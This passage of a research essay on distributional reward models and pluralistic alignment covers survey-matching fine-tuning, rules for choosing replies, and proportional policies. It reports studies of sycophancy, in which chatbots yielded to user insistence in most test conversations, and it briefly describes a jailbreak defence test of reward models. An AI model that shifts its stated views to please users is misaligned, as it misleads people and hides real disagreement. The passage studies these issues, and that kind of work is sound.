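Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The eight topics included gender, religion, politics and the Covid pandemic. Training on almost any topic improved the answers on almost every other. The largest of these gains were on trust in institutions after training on Covid or politics, and on the role of technology in daily life after training on opinions about technology companies. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related. This is plausible and agrees with SubPOP's weak results on guns. But part of the general improvement could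 again come from spreading probability more evenly, which would help on every topic. Subtracting the gain that a temperature adjustment alone produces would show how much of the improvement depends on the topic.

The evidence on free text is weaker still. Jo asked the original and the fine-tuned model eight open questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 replies to each. Jo found no discernible difference between the two models' replies. If that holds more generally, a model could match the public's answers on multiple-choice questions and still give everyone the same opinion in conversation. But the comparison was informal, and Jo didn't sort the replies by opinion or compare them with a survey. A proper test would do both, with a larger model.

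A language model can be trained directly on free text. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people each give a short answer. Asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers and 4 road signs. An answer can take several tokens, so the loss compares the model's predictions with people's answers at each token. It gives the first token 5 to 20 times as much weight as the others because the later tokens depend on it.

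Training reduced the average total variation distance on new questions from 0.74 to 0.67, so about two-thirds of the model's answers would still have to change to match people's. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched any person's fell from about 30% to about 20%. Jo used only a tenth of the questions for training, so more data might help.

Both kinds of training had side effects. The model trained on multiple-choice opinions did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model trained on *Family Feud* did better on MMLU but had learned to stop early, so it told jokes without punchlines and cut off about one story in three. A developer could limit such damage by keeping the fine-tuned model separate from the chatbot and using it only for survey questions.

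### Simulated respondents and real polls

The Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) tests whether "digital twins" can replace survey respondents. These are language models given a profile of a person and asked to answer as that person would. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

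These results are for prompted personas, and fine-tuning on survey results reduces some of the errors. Nearly universal answers are an extreme case of narrowing, which training on full distributions largely removed in the SubPOP tests. The larger errors for Republicans also shrank. Compared with prompting alone, fine-tuning reduced Llama 3's distance on OpinionQA from 0.174 to 0.093 for Republicans and from 0.118 to 0.079 for Democrats.

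Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, but fine-tuning may understate them. Cao and colleagues' models made countries look more alike than they are, so a pollster who switched from personas to a fine-tuned model might miss a divide instead of overstating it. SubPOP also describes each group by a single trait, while the twins represent individuals with many characteristics at once. Suh and colleagues leave open whether their models can predict the opinions of narrower groups, such as young Black Republicans.

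Fine-tuned models also have not yet been shown to predict opinion after their training data end, which is the ability that matters most to a pollster. SubPOP's training surveys run to 2023, but its test questions come from OpinionQA surveys dated 2017 to 2021 and from the 2022 GSS. Cao and colleagues trained and tested on the same wave of the World Values Survey. These experiments therefore test models on unfamiliar questions but not on new events. If a war or a scandal has changed people's minds, a model trained on older surveys would presumably predict the old opinion.

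A pollster could also skip both the personas and the fine-tuning, and ask a model to state the percentages. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, this worked surprisingly well for the chat version of Llama 3:

| Test | Token probabilities | Stated percentages | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.735 | 0.777 |
| Training questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.728 | 0.881 |
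| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.747 | 0.783 |

Fine-tuning has a large advantage on questions from the training data but an advantage of only about 0.04 on new questions, which are the ones a pollster would want to predict. Larger and newer models also state percentages more accurately than this one, as Grief-Albert and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6. The fine-tuning experiments mostly compare small models with themselves before training, so it is uncertain whether a fine-tuned small model would be more accurate on a new poll than a leading model's stated percentages.

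Suh and colleagues propose their models as an aid to survey design rather than a substitute for respondents. A researcher could use one to try out questions, or to decide which groups to sample more heavily. The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but maintains that the point of polling is to ask real people for their views. Developers also need new surveys to train these models on current data and to find out when their predictions are wrong.

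## Turning a predicted distribution into a decision

A predicted distribution shows how people would judge an answer, but a chatbot still has to give each user one reply. The developer must supply a rule for choosing that reply, and different sensible rules can lead to different replies from the same predictions.

### Five rules applied to one table

Suppose this time that 60% of the college chatbot's users are well-off and 40% are low-income, and that members of the same group all give the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbot can leave out the Pell Grant, mention it in one line or explain it in full.

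| Answer | Well-off users (60%) | Low-income users (40%) | Mean | 0.1 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the grant | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Mention it in one line | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Explain it in full | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 4 |

A developer could choose the answer with the highest mean rating, the answer that most people like best, or the answer with the highest 0.1 quantile of ratings. Two other rules can choose randomly among answers. One maximizes the average rating of the group with the lowest average, and the other gives each answer with probability equal to the share of people who like it best.

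| Rule | Choice | Average rating, well-off | Average rating, low-income | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | Explain in full | 4 | 10 | The distribution for each answer |
| Majority choice | Leave out | 10 | 0 | People's favorites |
| Low quantile | One line | 5 | 5 | The distribution for each answer |
| Best for the worst-off group | Leave out 37.5% of the time, explain in full 62.5% | 6.25 | 6.25 | Each group's ratings |
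| Proportional sampling | Leave out 60% of the time, explain in full 40% | 7.6 | 4 | People's favorites |

The best mixture for the worst-off group is the one where both groups do equally well. If w is the probability of leaving the grant out, this happens when 10w + 4(1 − w) = 10(1 − w), which gives w = 0.375. Both groups then average 6.25, compared with 5 for the one-line mention. But in 15% of conversations (0.4 × 0.375), a low-income student gets an answer they rate 0. If the developer may use only one answer, the one-line mention is also the best choice under this rule.

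The developer can't tell which answer each person prefers from separate distributions for the three answers. The same distributions would arise if 40% of users rated both leaving the grant out and explaining it in full at 10, 20% rated leaving it out at 10 and explaining it at 4, and 40% rated leaving it out at 0 and explaining it at 4. The one-line mention would then be the favorite of that last 40%, rather than nobody's favorite. To find favorites, the developer needs to know which ratings came from the same person, but not that person's name or income. To help the worst-off group, the developer has to sort annotators into groups, but the finished chatbot doesn't need information about which group a user belongs to.

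Other rules compromise between maximizing the mean and maximizing the result for the worst-off. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together instead of adding them. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same mean, but Nash welfare ranks the first higher because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. One comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to apply such a rule, but according to research that Halpern and colleagues survey, two are enough under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

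### Penalizing answers that some people rate very low

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether scoring responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution would defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful responses. They paired a safe response with a harmful one for each of these prompts and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often the model scored the more helpful of two responses to ordinary prompts higher.

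| Training judgments and model | Score used | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and variance | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
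| Both, categories | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, categories | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring responses by the 0.01 quantile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean. When the researchers used the mean, both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. A response that gives harmful help gets high marks from annotators who judge helpfulness and low marks from those who judge harmlessness, so its distribution is wide and its 0.01 quantile is low. With the quantile rule, the categorical model preferred about half as many harmful responses as the standard model, but lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. The test covers only the reward model's choices, and a chatbot trained on these scores might behave differently.

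Unlike a ranking by mean, a ranking by quantile also doesn't depend on how far apart the developer assumes the rating levels to be.

The rule worked well here because the low marks came from people whose task was to look for harm. It could do harm where a few people object to a sound answer. At the 0.01 quantile, slightly more than 1% of annotators can lower an answer's score to the minimum, so a small group that rejects vaccination could block accurate medical advice.

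Wang and colleagues used a milder penalty with their diffusion model, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean. In nine tests where the model picked the best of several answers, this raised the score by 0.06 to 0.38 points. With 32 candidate answers, for example, the score rose from 57.64 to 57.80. These gains are too small to matter much in practice. Five of the nine tests use problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where the predicted spread probably has little to do with human disagreement.

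The penalty was also weak. It subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, whereas the 0.01 quantile of a bell curve lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In the table of grant answers, the full explanation still ranks first with this penalty, scoring 5.2 against 5.0 for the one-line mention. Any penalty above 0.48 standard deviations puts the one-line mention first. The predicted distribution doesn't determine how much a dissatisfied minority should count, so the developer has to decide.

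### Sending contested answers to people

Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with the widest predicted distributions before releasing a model. Wang and colleagues tested an automatic version of this idea. For each pair of answers, they draw samples from both predicted distributions and compute p, the probability that one answer's sample is higher than the other's. Their measure of uncertainty is 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when one answer always has the higher sample.

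On the RMB benchmark, the model picked the more helpful answer in 80.8% of pairs. When the researchers set aside the 30% of pairs with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest was 88.1%. The same step raised accuracy on harmlessness from 74.0% to 78.5%. This implies the model was right on about 64% of the helpfulness pairs that were set aside and 63% of the harmlessness pairs, so the uncertainty measure does identify the decisions where human help would be most useful.

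However, people don't always dispute the decisions that the model may get wrong. If everyone rates two answers about equally, p is also near 50%. Tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that models are worse at finding real disputes.

A human reviewer can write a better answer, which none of the five rules can do. For the grant, the reviewer might put the details under a heading for families below a certain income. If both groups rated this answer 9, it would have the highest mean, the highest 0.1 quantile and the best result for the worst-off group. Majority choice and proportional sampling would still never select it, because each group would rate another answer higher.

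### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a policy model to maximize the average reward of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r_u is the reward model for group u. The method doesn't need group labels, because it infers the groups from annotators' choices:

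1. Start with one reward model for each group that the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own annotators, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
4. Find the reward model that gives the policy's current answers the lowest average score.
5. Update the policy to raise that score, then return to step 4.

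In the larger of the two experiments, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different tastes. By the fourth round, the method had assigned every annotator to the correct group. In a dataset with ten majority annotators for each minority annotator, a single-score model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred its answers to those of the original model. In one dataset, the MaxMin policy won 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other. A policy trained on single scores from the ten-to-one mix won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively.

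This comparison favors MaxMin, because its reward models learned from an even mix of the two groups. A single-score policy trained on an even mix is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, MaxMin raised the lower of the two groups' win rates by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points in the three datasets. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, and the gains could be due to chance. Real annotators would also be harder to sort into groups than simulated ones with a fixed set of tastes. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, adds that training on competing objectives can be unstable and that using multiple reward models takes a lot of computation.

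The objective also requires a common scale for the groups' scores, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 5 to all the low-income students' ratings in the table would leave their choices unchanged but make the students look better off. The rule would then leave out the grant 69% of the time instead of 37.5%. Measuring each group's gain over a fixed starting answer would remove the arbitrary zero point, but one group's points might still be worth more than another's.

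### Giving each opinion its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each answer a probability close to the share of people who like it best, using only votes on pairs. They set four requirements, or axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if people rank an answer higher, its probability never falls.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the policy favors it too.
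- **Population-proportional alignment:** if a share w of people like an answer best, the policy gives it a probability of at least αw. The number α is above 0 and may depend on the population, and α = 1 means that every answer gets its full share.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** by misreporting its preferences, a group with share w can't raise its favorite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. Only a group that includes everyone could make its favorite certain.

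RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model fails the last two axioms, because it always gives the answer with the highest score. Nash learning from human feedback also fails them. It looks for a policy whose answers would not lose a vote against any other policy's, so with a 51–49 split it always gives the majority's answer. Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly drawn person, meets all four axioms, but it requires knowing people's favorite answers, which votes on pairs don't reveal.

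Kim and colleagues get around this with an upper bound. Anyone who likes an answer best prefers it to every rival, so its share of favorites can't exceed its lowest share in any pairwise vote. The policy gives each answer a probability in proportion to this bound:

$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the grant example, leaving the grant out gets 60% of the vote against either rival, so its bound is 0.6. The full explanation gets 40% against either rival. The one-line mention gets 60% against the full explanation but only 40% against leaving the grant out, so both have a bound of 0.4. Dividing each bound by their sum, 1.4, gives a policy that leaves the grant out 43% of the time and gives each of the other answers 29% of the time. The one-line mention is nobody's favorite, but its 29% leaves the other two answers with only 71% of their proper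 shares.

With only two answers, the method gives exact proportions. With more, Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee every population an α above 2/M, where M is the number of answers. For 20 answers, the guarantee can be at most a tenth of each answer's proper share. A chatbot can write countless replies, so a developer would need to group them into a few opinions for the guarantee to be useful.

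The axioms also rule out always choosing an answer that beats every other answer by majority vote, because people who prefer a different answer would never get it. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional choice toward majority choice.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, people preferred standard RLHF's recommendations to a random movie 78% of the time, but its α was 0, so at least one movie with supporters was never recommended. Recommendations from the most proportional version of the new method beat a random movie 60% of the time, and every movie got at least 49% of its proportional share.

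The gains from training a small language model were less consistent. On questions about favorite colors with simulated voters, α rose from 0.000 with DPO to 0.088. On ordinary prompts, it rose from 0.132 to 0.143 when the voters differed in how expert they wanted the answers to be, and from 0.379 to 0.501 when they differed in preferred style. The measurements on ordinary prompts are noisy because an AI model both supplied the votes and classified the answers.

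### Whether current opinions deserve weight

Proportional methods are worth using only if a model ought to match a population. The argument that it should has three premises:

1. People's current opinions should carry weight in how a model answers.
2. The weight of each opinion should be the share of people who hold it.
3. One model should apply these weights by giving each opinion that often.

The premise that current opinions deserve weight is most convincing for questions of taste and values. No experiment can show how high a priority school spending should be, and the people who pay for schools and use them have a claim to be heard. A developer who disregards their views has to substitute other views, usually the developer's own.

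A model shouldn't answer factual questions according to how many people hold each opinion. If 55% of people hold a false belief, a proportional model would assert it in 55% of conversations. Majority choice would assert it every time, so this problem isn't a reason to prefer another way of counting opinions. The developer has to identify the questions that evidence can settle and answer them from the evidence.

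In a small example from Brodkey and colleagues, an AI model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas. A policy that gave each answer equally often had a distortion of 1.74 for the worst-off group, compared with 1.07 to 1.36 for the trained policies, partly because two of the six answers were false. In many disputes, it is harder to separate fact from value. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that people who disagree about values often also disagree about which facts matter.

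A predicted distribution can also include harmful opinions. If 10% of people favor violence against some group, the developer can remove that view and rescale the rest, so that a split of 54%, 36% and 10% becomes 60% and 40%. This is reasonable, but the developer then makes the most important decision by choosing what to filter. People also disagree about what is harmful, as when the annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive" over the same posts. The premise therefore holds only for questions of taste and values, and only within limits that someone has to set and defend.

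### Whether proportions are the right weight

A proportional policy weights everyone's opinion equally and keeps minority views from disappearing. It is also more stable than majority choice, which reverses if support for an answer rises from 49% to 51%, while a proportional policy changes by two points. People may also gain less by misreporting. In the movie test, a group that misreported raised its favorite's probability by an average of 6.1 points under RLHF, but by 0.09 points under one version of Kim and colleagues' method.

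But proportional sampling does not account for how strongly people feel or what they would accept as a second choice. In the grant example, 24% of all conversations (0.4 × 0.6) give a low-income student an answer they rate 0. The reviewer's answer, which both groups would rate 9, never appears.

Sampling also gives fewer people an answer they agree with. If 60% of users hold one opinion and 40% another, a model that always gives the more common opinion matches 60% of users. A model that samples opinions in proportion matches only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, on average. The argument for proportional sampling therefore has to be fairness between opinions rather than the number of users who agree with the answer.

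The shares also depend on which population is chosen. Americans and Russians gave very different answers about democracy and the economy, so a model that weighted the two countries equally would not describe opinion in either country.

Matching the predicted proportions makes more sense when the same person receives many answers. Someone who asks for a hundred story ideas is better served by a fair share of each kind than by a hundred versions of the most popular one. Halpern and colleagues suggest that sampling from several policies could be particularly valuable in creative work, because it preserves variety over repeated use.

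### Whether one model should reproduce the proportions

If opinions should be weighted by how many people hold them, a model can apply those weights by describing the main positions and how much support each has. This would tell every user more than a reply giving one opinion chosen at random, since a user who asks only once can't tell how common that opinion is. The description depends on accurate percentages, so a published survey, where one exists, is a better source than the model's own forecast.

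A better argument for sampling is that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might slowly pull the public toward an opinion if it always expressed that opinion. Sampling would spread its influence across opinions in proportion to how many people already hold them. But a chatbot that explained the main positions without endorsing one would also avoid this danger, and it wouldn't push any user toward a randomly chosen side.

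Another objection, from Vishwarupe and colleagues, is that a model can match a population by agreeing with everyone. Suppose 60% of users say they support a policy, 40% say they oppose it, and the chatbot agrees with each of them. Its answers match the population exactly, but no user encounters a different view. Asking the chatbot survey questions without stating the user's opinion would not reveal this. A developer should therefore repeat the questions with a supporter, an opponent and an undecided user, and check how much the answers change.

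The researchers tested how two older models respond to pressure, using 198 short conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. In each, the user made a claim about a disputed topic, then insisted on a stronger version without offering new evidence. Claude moved toward the user's view in 73% of conversations and GPT-4o in 81%. Human coders judged that only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's were based on a reason rather than on the user's insistence.

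These rates probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the conversations to apply pressure, and the coders counted a revision as giving in when its basis was unclear. In about a third of the conversations, the user's original claim was also broadly correct, so some agreement was appropriate. But the results show that a model's answers can depend heavily on what the user wants to hear, which an overall distribution would hide.

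Using a separate model for each individual would avoid random answers. In the grant example, every student would get an answer they rate 10. Those answers are tailored to each student's circumstances, which determine what information is useful. Tailoring political answers to a user's opinions is much less attractive, and Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

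A consensus model, by contrast, suits cases where everyone must live with the same answer, such as the wording of a public guideline. Halpern and colleagues note that a system could combine the answers of several models into one consensus statement. A distributional reward model could then help check whether the statement is a compromise that nobody strongly rejects or one that divides people.

### Opinions after reflection

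Surveys such as those in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA record what people think when asked. Some people would answer differently after learning more, hearing the other side or noticing that two of their own views conflict. The well-off students, for example, may see the grant as clutter only because they have never considered who needs it. If on reflection they rated leaving it out at 6 and the full explanation at 7, everyone would prefer the full explanation, and all five rules would choose it. Learning what people would think on reflection could therefore matter more than choosing between the rules.

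It is much harder to measure, because the result depends on what information people get and who selects it, and not every change of mind is an improvement. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish revising a position because of new evidence or arguments from revising it under pressure. They apply this distinction to chatbots, but it is also a sensible test of whether a person has reflected or given in. They acknowledge that coders with different standards will disagree about what counts as a good reason.

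A researcher could ask one random half of a sample a question immediately, and ask the other half after they had read the best arguments from each side and had a few days to think. The difference between the two distributions would estimate the effect of that kind of reflection. Halpern and colleagues also mention AI tools that help groups deliberate and find shared positions. Because these tools are designed to promote agreement, a researcher who uses them should ask participants for their views privately afterward to see how much disagreement remains. A distributional reward model will predict only the kind of judgment, quick or considered, that the developer collects.
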